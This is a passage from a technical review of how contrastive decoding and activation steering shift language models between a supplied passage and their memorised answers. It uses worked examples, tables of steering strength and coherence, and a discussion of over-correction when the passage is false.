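At $\alpha = 2$, Lyon leads by 4, and 3 of those points are new support that no layer had taken away.

The two cities draw level at $\alpha = 2/3$, the gap divided by the total lowering. If Lyon had trailed by 4 instead, the threshold would be 4/3. Cancelling all the lowering would then still leave Lyon 1 point behind, and only new support could put it ahead. In this simplified picture, cancelling is enough only when the layers have lowered the chosen answer by more than the gap.

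Ma and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on every dataset. When they varied it on Natural Questions, accuracy peaked at 1 and was lower at 2. They conclude that exact neutralisation is the most balanced intervention. However, accuracy could also peak at 1 if that value already pushed the model toward the chosen token strongly enough to fix most of the fixable answers, while larger values mainly enforced bad choices. They note that at extreme values the method amounts to outputting the chosen token directly.

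### The rival and the later layers

The table is based on the assumption that each patch reaches the end of the network unchanged. To a first approximation, a patch at layer $l$ changes the chosen token's logit by $w \cdot J_l\,\phi_l$, where the matrix $J_l$ describes how a small change at that layer alters the final hidden state. Ma and colleagues replace $J_l$ with the identity matrix, as if the later layers did not respond to the patch. Their guarantee that the chosen token's logit will rise depends on this assumption.

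The table also keeps Paris's logit fixed, but a patch along Lyon's row raises every token whose row points in a similar direction. Under the same linear approximation,

$$\Delta z_{\text{Paris}} = c\,\Delta z_{\text{Lyon}}, \qquad c = \frac{w_{\text{Paris}} \cdot w_{\text{Lyon}}}{\lVert w_{\text{Lyon}} \rVert^2}$$

The names of two French cities appear in similar sentences, so $c$ is probably positive. If $c$ were 0.4, setting $\alpha$ to 1 would raise Lyon by 3 and Paris by 1.2, leaving Lyon still 0.2 below Paris.

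Later layers may also counteract an intervention. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two feed-forward units carried about half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in those units step by step and measured how 81 later directions responded. In 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly in proportion to the signal. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the signal less as it weakened, and the other 16 passed it on.

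The ratio of 52 to 16 doesn't carry over to other tasks, because the researchers selected directions associated with words such as "true" and "false". But if factual answers have similar counterweights, layer 25 would offset more of the effect of a patch that raises Lyon in layer 20, and adding up the cancelled contributions would overstate Lyon's lead.

### Does zero mean neutral?

Ma and colleagues describe CoRect as "disinhibition rather than injection". This treats a negative contribution as an obstacle to the answer caused by the conflict. But negative contributions are also normal when there is no conflict. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts that it could complete correctly, with no contradicting passage. The model's late feed-forward layers tended to lower the logit of the most likely token, though that token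 remained the most likely.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found the same on a finer scale by adding up the contributions of individual feed-forward units and attention channels in 18 models. The median total of contributions against the predicted token was seven times the net contribution in its favour, or about seven against for every eight in favour. CoRect would therefore probably find layers to cancel even if nothing were suppressing the passage's answer.

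Raw logits create another problem for the sign test. As *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A layer that lowers every logit by 2 has no effect on the answer, but CoRect would treat it as suppressing Lyon. The patch would raise Lyon by 2 and most other tokens by less, so it would give Lyon new support even at $\alpha = 1$. McGrath and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary before measuring a layer's effect.

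The sign test also misses some layers that favour the prior. If a layer raises Lyon by 1 and Paris by 4, it moves the gap 3 points toward Paris. CoRect leaves that layer alone because its contribution to Lyon is positive. The method never directly reduces support for Paris.

Ahmad and colleagues argue more generally that setting a component to zero is not necessarily neutral. They define the neutral value by comparing two matched prompts. Suppose a layer contributes −2 to the passage's answer when there is a conflict and −1.5 on a matched prompt without one. The conflict accounts for half a point, and $\alpha = 0.25$ would remove it. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 zeroes the layer's contribution, which adds another 1.5 points. On their scale, the original value is 1, the midpoint between the two prompts is 0, and the value from the matched prompt is −1. Zeroing this layer would put it at −7, far outside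 the range in which they found a proportional response.

Calling the patch "disinhibition" also obscures how much its effect depends on the chosen answer. The patch points along that token's output direction at every value of $\alpha$, including 1. If the selection step had picked Marseille, the same formula would have supported Marseille. CoRect cancels only the negative contributions. If three layers contributed −2, −1 and +4 to Lyon's score, removing all three would lower the score by 1, whereas CoRect removes only the first two and raises it by 3.

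*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to pure suppression because it scales down a layer's whole output, not just its effect on one token. If a layer contributes −2 to Lyon's score and +3 to Paris's, halving its output raises Lyon's score by 1 and lowers Paris's by 1.5, without anyone having to specify either city. The calibration step that follows is not suppression in this sense.

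At $\alpha = 1$, CoRect is a limited form of overriding. It picks an answer but pushes toward it only as hard as the layers had pushed against it, so the model can still produce something else. This is why it could write "Cliff Richard" where forcing the selected token produced "Ciff Richard".

### Where the two levels meet

At the last layer, changing the hidden state and changing the logits are almost the same operation. If $W$ is the unembedding matrix and the final normalisation is left out, adding a vector $v$ to the last hidden state $h_L$ gives

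$$W(h_L + v) = W h_L + W v$$

The term $Wv$ contains one number per token and does not depend on the prompt, so it is a fixed bias on the logits, like the bonus for Lyon in constrained decoding. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) bases its theory on a simplified model in which all steering takes this form. In a real model, the normalisation divides the state by a measure of its size, so a vector that increases the size also shrinks the existing differences between logits. The equation is nearly exact when the size hardly changes.

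A CoRect patch in the last layer is therefore a correction to the logits, which a decoder could make without touching the hidden states.

Every last-layer vector corresponds to a set of token biases, but most sets of biases don't correspond to any vector. The vector has a few thousand numbers and the vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, so the vector cannot set each token's bias separately. For example, a decoder can raise only the score of "Lyon", while a vector that raises it will usually change the score of "Paris" as well.

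In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) show that forcing one token can reproduce most of the effect of a hidden-state intervention. They trained steering vectors for mathematics problems, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its response with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, produced about three quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy.

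A single fixed bias does little to resolve knowledge conflicts, because a bonus for Lyon helps with one question and spoils the answer to the next. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) show this limitation mathematically in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, where they learn one bias vector and add it at every step of every response. The vector can match the ideal correction exactly if that correction favours the same tokens by the same amounts after every prompt and every piece of generated text. CAD and CoRect avoid this restriction by computing a new correction for each token.

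### What an earlier change adds

A vector added before the last layer goes through further computation, so its effect can depend on the text. Sinii and colleagues got a larger gain from a vector at the second-to-last layer than from one at the last layer. When they instead added the second-to-last-layer vector after the last layer, where no layer could process it, the gain fell to about that of the last-layer vector. In the Qwen model, the last feed-forward module accounted for most of the difference.

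They also compared how vectors at different layers changed the state at the end of the network. The changes produced by vectors at all the earlier layers had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, but the change produced by the last-layer vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 with the others. These vectors came from training on mathematics, so the result shows that later layers can transform a steering vector, but not what they would do to one for a knowledge conflict.

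For the capital-city question, a logit bias can only rerank tokens the network has already scored, but a vector at layer 16 could change which answer the later layers retrieve. Minder and colleagues suggest that their direction in Llama works this way.

The two also differ in how they affect later tokens. Adding a vector at layer 16 at the position of "A:" changes the state at that position from that layer on, and the tokens after the answer can attend to the changed states. A vector added after the last layer affects the rest of the response only through the answer token, as a forced token does. An earlier intervention might therefore stop the model from adding that the capital is really Paris, even when both methods produce Lyon as the answer.

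### Steering as a prior, context as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a way to put prompts and steering on the same scale. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, such as whether or not it should answer as a narcissist would. In their account, steering changes the prior odds, and examples in the prompt add evidence:

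$$\log \text{odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\beta}$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial log-odds, $m$ the multiplier on the steering vector and $N$ the number of examples. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ set the effects of $m$ and $N$ respectively, and $\beta$ makes each further example count for less.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about five personas and up to 128 examples. The fitted formula predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting (correlation 0.98) and the number of examples the model needed before it switched to the persona (correlation 0.97). If $b$ is −4, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the switch takes 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 4.

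The formula predicts that the effects of steering and context add in log-odds. More of one means less of the other is needed to reach the same odds, and a small change in either can flip the answer when the odds are nearly even.

The earlier CAD example shows what this would mean for a knowledge conflict. The passage raised the log-odds of Lyon against Paris from −2.20 to −0.41, so it supplied 1.79 points of evidence. The table shows the effect of adding a constant steering shift toward Lyon.

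| Steering shift | Lyon without the passage | Lyon with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.41 | 14% | 50% |
| 2.20 | 50% | 86% |
| 4.00 | 86% | 97% |

The answer changes once the shift passes 0.41, when most of the prior is still in place. At 2.20 the prior favors neither city, so the passage alone determines the answer. Beyond that, the model gives Lyon the higher probability even without a passage, so steering has replaced one prior with another. Whether the answer changes is therefore a poor test of overriding. A better test is to apply the same shift without the passage, as Lou and colleagues did.

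CAD looks different on this scale from what its name as a subtraction suggests. If $e$ is the passage's evidence, the log-odds are $b$ without the passage and $b + e$ with it, and CAD gives

$$(1+\alpha)(b+e) - \alpha b = b + (1+\alpha)e$$

CAD keeps the prior $b$ at full strength and counts the passage's evidence more than once. With $\alpha = 1$, the log-odds are −2.20 + 2 × 1.79 = 1.39, or 80% for Lyon, as before. When the passage favors neither answer, CAD doesn't change the odds between them, but a constant steering shift does.

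Applying the formula to facts goes beyond what Bigelow and colleagues tested. Their evidence was example answers, not a passage stating a fact, and their theory covers only two competing hypotheses. The theory also assumes that steering shifts the odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. But a vector like the one in ContextFocus pushes toward whatever the passage names, so without a passage it should not favour Lyon. For such vectors, the two hypotheses would have to be "follow the passage" and "answer from memory".

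The straight-line relation also held only over a limited range of multipliers, from −3 to 3 on some personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 on others, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. *Why Steering Works* (2026) likewise finds that log-odds change almost linearly at small strengths and very unevenly at large ones.

Finally, the formula describes averages over many prompts, and priors differ in strength between questions. A shift of 2.20 would exactly neutralise the prior for Paris in this example, but it would override a weaker prior and only partly remove a stronger one. A steering vector with a fixed multiplier can therefore suppress the prior on one question and override it on another.

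## Why does intervention strength matter, and what does it do to representations?

A steering vector has to be strong enough to change the answer without damaging the rest of the text. Anand and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a passage naming Brian Niccol as the CEO of Starbucks and asked who held the job. Without steering, the model named Kevin Johnson and added that Niccol ran the restaurant chain Chipotle. With the ContextFocus vector multiplied by 1 or 2, it answered "Brian Niccol". With a multiplier of 3, it stopped partway through the name, at "Brian Nic".

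### From too weak to too strong

Taimeskhanov and colleagues published a theory of this pattern in February 2026. Their simplified model treats steering as a fixed bias on the logits, and their vector, like the one in ContextFocus, is a difference between two averages. It follows from their definitions that steering with multiplier $m$ changes a token's probability to

$$p_m(t) \propto p(t)\, e^{m\,g(t)}$$

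where $g(t)$ is the token's average log-probability after prompts that show the wanted behaviour minus its average after contrasting prompts. Each unit of $m$ therefore adds $g(t)$ to the token's logit.

Suppose Paris again has a logit of 12 and Lyon 11. The word "text", which is common in answers that refer to a passage, has a logit of 4. Let $g$ be 0 for Paris, 2 for Lyon and 4 for "text".

| Multiplier | Paris | Lyon | "text" |
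|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 38% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 91% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

When the model is asked about a capital city, applying the vector at a strength of 0.25 changes the probabilities, but greedy decoding still produces "Paris". Between 0.5 and 3.5, "Lyon" is the most likely answer. Above 3.5, the model outputs "text".

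Lyon's probability falls once the strength $m$ passes 2, even though the vector favours Lyon at every strength. Probabilities must add up to one, so a token's probability rises only while its $g$ is higher than the average $g$ of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with $m$ as probability shifts to the tokens with the highest $g$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls as $m$ increases. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest $g$, whose probabilities keep rising, and those with the lowest, whose probabilities keep falling.

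The useful range also depends on how strong the prior is. If Lyon's logit were 7 instead of 11, "text" would catch up with Paris at a multiplier of 2, while Lyon's logit would still be one point below both. No multiplier would then make Lyon the most likely answer.

### Costs at small and large strengths

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts a text: it is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually come next. According to the theory, weak steering raises it by about

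$$\Delta \text{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} V m^2$$

where $V$ is the variance of $g$ over the tokens the model might produce, averaged over contexts. Halving the multiplier cuts this cost to a quarter but only halves the shift in log-odds between two answers. Small multipliers are therefore cheap for what they do, although what they do may not be enough to change the answer.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall performance. Their proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the data exactly, so any change makes predictions worse. In a knowledge conflict where the passage is right, the model's prediction is already wrong, and steering can improve it. The harm is then to the other text the model produces while the vector is applied.

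At very large strengths the damage levels off, because real networks normalise the hidden state before computing the logits, and a very long steering vector makes up nearly all of that state. If the vector is at right angles to the original state and equally long, the original state keeps 71% of its size after normalisation. This drops to 32% if the vector is three times as long, and to 10% if it is ten times as long. Later layers cannot correct this, because they also read normalised states, which limits how much they can add. In the limit, the logits depend only on the vector, so the model gives the same output for every prompt.

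The probability of a whole concept behaves differently from that of a single word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues treat a concept as a set of tokens and show that the target concept's average probability rises with steering strength along an S-shaped curve. If Lyon and "text" belonged to the same concept, its combined probability would be almost 100% at a multiplier of 5, with nearly all of it on one word. Output can therefore pass a test that only looks for the concept even when the text has collapsed. The paper mistakenly describes most other concepts as returning to their unsteered probability at large strengths, but its formula sends them to zero.

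The theory was tested on eleven models, with vectors for 12 traits and topics such as joy and mathematics. As steering strength increased, most tracked tokens became more likely and then less likely. At a multiplier of 200, the vector for joy put "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, but in some cases a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the output degenerated. When the vector was applied at the final layer, the tokens that took over were generally those with extreme values of $g$. This pattern did not hold at intermediate layers, where methods such as ContextFocus act. The theory therefore describes the general effect of increasing steering strength better than it predicts which words will replace the answer.

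### Stronger steering toward the passage

ContextFocus shows the same rise and fall. Anand and colleagues varied its multiplier on Llama-3.1-8B and counted a response as looping if its measure of immediate repetition of one- to three-token phrases exceeded 5%. All figures are percentages of responses, and the remainder is 100 minus the first two columns.

| Multiplier | Passage's answer | Original answer | Remainder | Looping |
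|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | 30.4 | 33.5 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 7.5 | 21.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 36.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 5.0 | 70.7 | 52.9 |

The original answer keeps declining after the passage's answer has started to fall, so the model is increasingly giving neither answer rather than returning to its prior. The memorisation ratio does not show this because it excludes responses that contain neither answer. The ratio was 9.6% at a multiplier of 2 and 9.3% at 3, which makes the stronger setting look slightly better.

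Looping explains only part of the drop at 3. The share of passage answers fell by 13.5 points from its peak, while only 4.2% of responses looped. Cut-off names such as "Brian Nic" probably account for some of the rest, since they contain no repetition and don't match the expected answer. (Strong contrastive decoding also cuts names short.)

Other outputs did loop. In one test, the passage described the first Harry Potter book and the question was about a prophecy in the fifth. Without steering, the model answered at length from memory. At multipliers of 1 and 2, it replied that the text did not mention a prophecy. At 3, it began to describe one and got stuck repeating "mother's".

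The paper's caption labels these figures as NQ-Swap results, but the appendix that discusses them describes them as results on ConFiQA's single-fact questions. ConFiQA is more likely, because the scores at 0 and 2 are close to the paper's main results on that set (35.3% and 70.9%) and further from those on NQ-Swap (55.5% and 75.4%).

Anand and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 in their main experiments. Even at this strength, the repetition measure rose in Llama-3.1-8B on all three parts of ConFiQA, but it stayed below 0.1%. They note that a stronger intervention would help with some questions but damage the output on a few others.

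Lou and colleagues say their knowledge selection direction is stable under small changes to its coefficient. They took the direction and its coefficients from NQ-Swap, applied them to Llama-3.1-8B on other test sets, and reported results at neighbouring strengths. Their MacNoise figures only partly support the claim. The percentages appear to be shares of the outputs counted as valid, since 21.1% corresponds to 31 of 147. The last column shows them recalculated as shares of the 1,047 outputs that were valid without steering.

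| Coefficient | Valid outputs | Passage's answer, valid outputs | Passage's answer, all 1,047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,047 | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| −1.0 | 855 | 42.2% | 34.5% |
| −1.2 | 796 | 43.1% | 32.8% |
| −1.4 (chosen) | 706 | 43.8% | 29.5% |
| −1.6 | 147 | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| −1.8 | 124 | 23.4% | 2.8% |

If the missing outputs are counted as failures, the chosen coefficient gains about 2 points over no steering instead of 16, and weaker steering does better. On ParaConflict, steering raises the reported rate from 81.8% to 98.8% but reduces the number of valid outputs from 1,711 to 1,292. By the same calculation, the model gives the passage's answer in only 74.6% of the original 1,711 cases, which is lower than without steering.

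This reading is uncertain because the appendix doesn't explain what made an output invalid. The count for MacNoise also drops from 706 to 147 between two neighbouring coefficients. A similar drop occurs in the push toward the prior, from 689 to 159. Broken text could cause these drops, but so could running those settings on fewer prompts.

### Answers that change back

Steering can also fail at intermediate strength because the model corrects itself partway through an answer. Lou and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which country joined Mexico and the United States in the NAFTA trade agreement, and gave it a passage in which "Brooklyn" had replaced "Canada". Without steering, the model answered Canada. With intermediate steering toward the passage, it wrote "Brooklyn" and then added that this was incorrect and the answer was Canada. Only stronger steering made it answer Brooklyn without correcting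 itself.

Their method steers only the last prompt token, so it directly affects only the first word of the answer. Once "Brooklyn" is in the text, the model can evaluate it much as it would a forced token and reject it.

The model does not always shift steadily from one answer to the other. In another example, it was asked which country borders both Belarus and Romania, and the passage gave "Kentucky" as the answer. At a coefficient of −0.3, the model answered Ukraine and mentioned Kentucky in a note. At −0.6 and −1.0 it answered only Ukraine, so the stronger push removed the only sign of the passage. When asked where the *Titanic* sank, with a passage giving Saint Petersburg, the model named both places at every strength shown, and its sentence was garbled at −1.0. Lou and colleagues present smooth curves averaged over many questions, and they warn that individual answers may not change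 smoothly.

The apparent effect of intervention strength therefore depends on how a study scores mixed answers. Lou and colleagues count a response toward a source only if it contains that source's answer and not the other's. Under this rule, the reply that corrected "Brooklyn" to "Canada" counts for neither source, even though the intervention changed its first word.

### How to measure the damage

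The simplest measures computed directly from hidden states are the change in a state's length after steering and the angle between the original and steered states. A large change in either is a warning, but a small change in length is little reassurance, as Zhang and Lin's results showed. The angle measures how far the state has turned, but not whether it has turned toward something the later layers use.

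Another approach compares the steered state with the states that ordinary text produces, usually by measuring the shift relative to the normal spread in that direction. If ordinary states typically vary by 3 units along one direction and by 1 along another, a shift of 1 unit is unremarkable along the first but large along the second. However, a state can look normal by this measure and still be wrong for the prompt, as it would if steering replaced the state for a question about France with the state for a question about Spain.

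Most studies of steering judge the output instead. Each of the common measures has blind spots.

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| How well the steered model predicts ordinary text | Damage limited to certain prompts, such as short questions about a passage |
| How well the unsteered model predicts the steered output | Loops, because repeated text is easy to predict, and fluent errors |
| Similarity in meaning to a reference response | One wrong name in an otherwise similar sentence |
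| Coherence ratings from another model | Fluent errors and lost ability on other tasks |
| Repetition counts | Cut-off names and answers about the wrong subject |
| Scores on unrelated tasks | Damage that appears only when the prompt contains a passage |

Coherence ratings from different studies are also hard to compare. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to rate fluency, structure and grammar. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used one to rate whether the response made sense as an answer to the question. A well-written reply on the wrong subject could score highly on the first scale and poorly on the second, and neither scale measures factual accuracy.

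The April study by Herbster and colleagues shows that steering can reduce a model's general ability even when its coherence score stays high. The study concerned honesty and compassion, not the use of passages. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to hide a failure or to be dismissive, then steered them toward the opposite trait. They selected settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence score of a model with a well-behaved system prompt. Even at those settings, adding a fixed vector lowered scores on all three tests of general ability: MMLU, which consists of exam questions, and AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates replies to general requests.

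Over ten turns with a simulated user in distress, the fixed vector kept Llama's replies compassionate, but they became less coherent. It also produced more repeated sentences and phrases than the study's two other methods. Unsteered models repeat themselves more as a conversation grows too, so the researchers measured them for comparison. Most knowledge-conflict tests, which require only one short answer, would miss this kind of decline.

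### Fewer layers and positions

The hidden state is a running sum, so vectors added at several layers accumulate. Cao and colleagues tested this kind of steering on Qwen3.5-27B, again for a behaviour unrelated to passages. They added vectors at the first 16 of the model's 64 layers and rated the coherence of its responses to 313 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Strength | Coherent responses (above 50) | Mean coherence |
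|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.1 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.3 |

The broken outputs included repeated formatting markers and nearly empty text. Such outputs can make an intervention look harmless because they do not show the target behaviour. Cao and colleagues warn against interpreting low rates of that behaviour at high intervention strengths as a return to normal.

A separate test at strength 3 added vectors at only four middle layers, during the prompt and the first three steps of the response. All 313 responses were coherent. This is encouraging for narrower interventions, but the vectors also came from a model fine-tuned on different data, so either the change of vectors or the change of layers could explain the result.

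The choice of layer also matters when the intervention is applied to only one. In Herbster and colleagues' tests on an 80-layer Llama model, a fixed vector for compassion worked best at layer 29. Beyond layer 30, high multipliers severely damaged coherence.

Intervening at fewer positions does not guarantee valid outputs either. Lou and colleagues altered a single position in a single layer, and the number of valid outputs still fell as they strengthened the intervention.

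### Letting the push fade

A short factual answer needs a push mainly on its first few tokens. After "Brian", the model only has to finish the name, and continued steering can interfere with that. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reduces the strength as the response proceeds:

$$m_t = m_0 \left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

Here $m_0$ is the initial strength, $t$ counts the generated tokens from zero, and $\omega$ and $k$ control how quickly the strength falls. With $m_0 = 600$, $\omega = 1$ and $k = 3$, the strength is 600 for the first token, 75 for the second, 22 for the third and about 1 by the eighth. Xie used similar values to make the small model Gemma-2-2B solve mathematics problems step by step, using a single sparse-autoencoder feature linked to reasoning as the vector. At constant strength this feature could make the model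 repeat one word, such as "Since", but with fading strength the model produced worked solutions.

Xie also rescales each steered state to its original length. This prevents the state from growing, but it does not limit how much its direction changes. If the added vector is much longer than the state, the rescaled result still points in almost the same direction as the vector.

According to Xie, steering that weakens as generation proceeds worked much like adding a guiding word to the prompt. That fits Sinii and colleagues' finding that the single word "To" reproduced most of the gain from a last-layer vector. If the early tokens determine how the response develops, steering later tokens adds risk for little benefit.

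Some tasks need a constant push. Writing in lower case is one, because every word has to follow the rule. Xie kept the strength fixed for format instructions like this, and a vector based on average differences made Gemma-2-9B write in lower case 95.6% of the time without being told to. A long answer based on a passage may need something between a constant push and a fading one, because the prior can return in any sentence. The evidence for fading comes from mathematics, with one run per setting, so it doesn't show how quickly a push toward a passage could safely fade.

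### Limiting collateral changes

Another remedy changes the direction of the push instead of its duration. Steering toward one feature also moves the state along other directions that overlap with it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the resulting *collateral damage* as the expected squared change along directions other than the target. If $h$ is the original state and $x$ the steered one, both scaled to length 1, they estimate it as

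$$D = (x-h)^{\top}\, \Sigma\, (x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[h_{\text{ref}} h_{\text{ref}}^{\top}\big]$$

where $h_{\text{ref}}$ stands for hidden states collected from reference text. The matrix $\Sigma$ makes changes more expensive along directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

This reverses the ranking from the earlier measure of distance. Ordinary states vary by 3 units along the first of the two directions and by 1 unit along the second. If they average zero along both, $D$ is nine times as large for a shift along the first as for a shift of the same size along the second, even though the first shift is more normal by the earlier measure. Keeping $D$ low therefore does not ensure that the state stays normal. The two measures capture different harms, since a shift along a heavily used direction may scramble information that later layers rely on, while a shift along a rarely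 used one may produce a state unlike any the network has processed before.

COAST fixes how closely the steered state must align with the target direction and keeps the state's length unchanged. Among all states that meet both conditions, it searches for the one with the smallest $D$. If every direction mattered equally, COAST would rotate the state toward the target by the shortest route. When some directions matter more, it takes a longer route that changes the state less along them.

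On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks fell as collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. These correlations support the formula less than their size suggests, because if the compared settings differed mainly in strength, a simpler measure such as the distance between $x$ and $h$ might correlate almost as well. The comparison between methods is more informative. At the same success in changing the target behaviour, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than adding a vector, and it increased computation by only 0.9% to 4%. The target behaviour was again unrelated to passages. Collateral damage might be harder to limit in this way with a vector toward the passage, because the directions that carry information from the prompt are ones that ordinary text uses heavily.

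### Setting the strength for each input

A multiplier that suits one prompt can be too weak or too strong for the next. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt, which is an argument for choosing the strength separately for each prompt. Their practical advice, however, still gives one value for all prompts. They suggest finding the highest multiplier at which the text is still coherent, then searching below it for the one that brings out the target concept most while keeping cross-entropy within a set limit.

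Herbster and colleagues set the strength separately for every token. They train a simple classifier to separate hidden states that show the wanted trait from those that do not. This gives a direction $u$ and a threshold $b$. If $\rho = u \cdot h$ is the amount of that direction in a state, their two methods are

$$\text{target: } h' = h + (s-\rho)\,u \qquad\qquad \text{mirror: } h' = h + 2m(b-\rho)\,u$$

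and both apply only when $\rho$ is below $b$. The target method moves every such state to the same value $s$, typical of the wanted trait. With $m = 1$, the mirror method moves it as far above the threshold as it was below. If the threshold is 0, a state at −4 moves to 4, a state at −0.5 moves to 0.5, and a state at 3 stays where it is. A fixed vector would have moved all three by the same amount.

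At their best settings, all three methods restored the wanted traits to a similar degree. The mirror method preserved general ability best and produced the least repetition. The target method did nearly as well, except when steering Llama toward honesty, where the hidden states for neutral text, such as exam questions, lay near or below the threshold. The target method therefore moved many of them all the way to $s$, while the mirror method moved those near the threshold only slightly. The mirror and target methods were also less sensitive to changes in layer and multiplier than the fixed vector, whose performance dropped sharply after small changes.

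Applying this to knowledge conflicts would require a threshold that separates states in which the model relies on the passage from those in which it relies on its prior. That could be difficult, because Lou and colleagues' vector partly encodes whether a passage is present, and a threshold along it might mostly detect that.

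## What happens when the passage is wrong, irrelevant or already agrees?

Setting the right strength for each input doesn't help if the push goes in the wrong direction. *Over-correction* is the harm from pushing a model toward the passage when it should have kept its own answer. The model may adopt a false claim, copy a word from an irrelevant passage, or lose a correct answer that the passage already supported.

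### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is *faithful* if it matches the passage and *true* if it matches the world. Test sets with false passages, such as NQ-Swap and ConFiQA, measure faithfulness, so a method scores higher the more often it makes the model repeat something false. Lou and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 62% to 82% on RGB, a set with deliberately false documents, by steering the model toward the passage. They describe success on this test as choosing the supplied evidence over a plausible answer from memory. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their contrastive decoder FIDES can follow wrong or maliciously edited evidence, because it doesn't check facts.

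Faithfulness to the passage is a sensible goal when someone asks what is in a contract or a novel. But someone who asks for the capital of France wants the truth, and if the passage gives the capital as Lyon, a method that makes the model more faithful to it makes the answer worse.

### Measuring both directions

Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench to test contrastive decoding. They collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms from DBpedia, a database based on Wikipedia. Each fact comes with three phrasings of a question, a correct passage, and a false passage that replaces the answer with a similar name. To check what each model already knows, the researchers first ask it all three phrasings without a passage. They count its prior as right if it answers all three correctly and as wrong if it misses all three, and they discard facts with mixed results.

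They then draw 400 items for each of three situations. In *correction*, the prior is wrong and the passage is right. In *resistance*, the prior is right and the passage is wrong. In *agreement*, both are right. The table gives exact-match scores for greedy decoding with the passage and for CAD with α = 1.

| Model | Correction, greedy | Correction, CAD | Resistance, greedy | Resistance, CAD | Agreement, greedy | Agreement, CAD |
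|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5 | 21.75 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 64.75 | 21.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.25 | 70.5 | 5.25 | 0.25 | 82.75 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 | 25.75 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 86.0 | 36.25 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5 | 66.0 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 93.75 | 72.5 |

CAD scores below 1 on resistance with every model, but greedy decoding scores only 1 to 5.25, so most of the drop comes from adding the passage, before any intervention. Without a passage, Llama3-8B scored 92% on the resistance items, Qwen2.5-7B 74% and Mistral-7B 72%. For example, all four models answer from memory that the capital of France is Paris, but under greedy decoding all four switch to Lyon when the passage names Lyon.

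On agreement items, CAD itself causes the damage, often through the over-long, cut-off or broken responses that strong contrast produces.

### Letting confidence choose the direction

Jiang and colleagues' own decoder, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can push either way. At each token it compares the highest probability in the run with the passage to the highest probability in the run without it. If the run with the passage is more confident, ARR pushes away from the prior, as CAD does. Otherwise it mixes some of the prior back in. In terms of the power family's parameter τ, the rule is

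$$\tau = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if } \max_v p_{\text{ctx}}(v) > \max_v p_{\text{prior}}(v) \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The strength $s$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two runs, as in AdaCAD, so ARR changes little when the runs agree and more as they diverge.

Suppose the model gives Paris 90% and Lyon 10% without the passage. The table shows what ARR does as the passage becomes more persuasive.

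| Lyon with the passage | Top probability with and without the passage | τ | Lyon after ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% and 90% | 0.91 | 36% |
| 85% | 85% and 90% | 0.54 | 48% |
| 95% | 95% and 90% | 1.62 | 99.8% |

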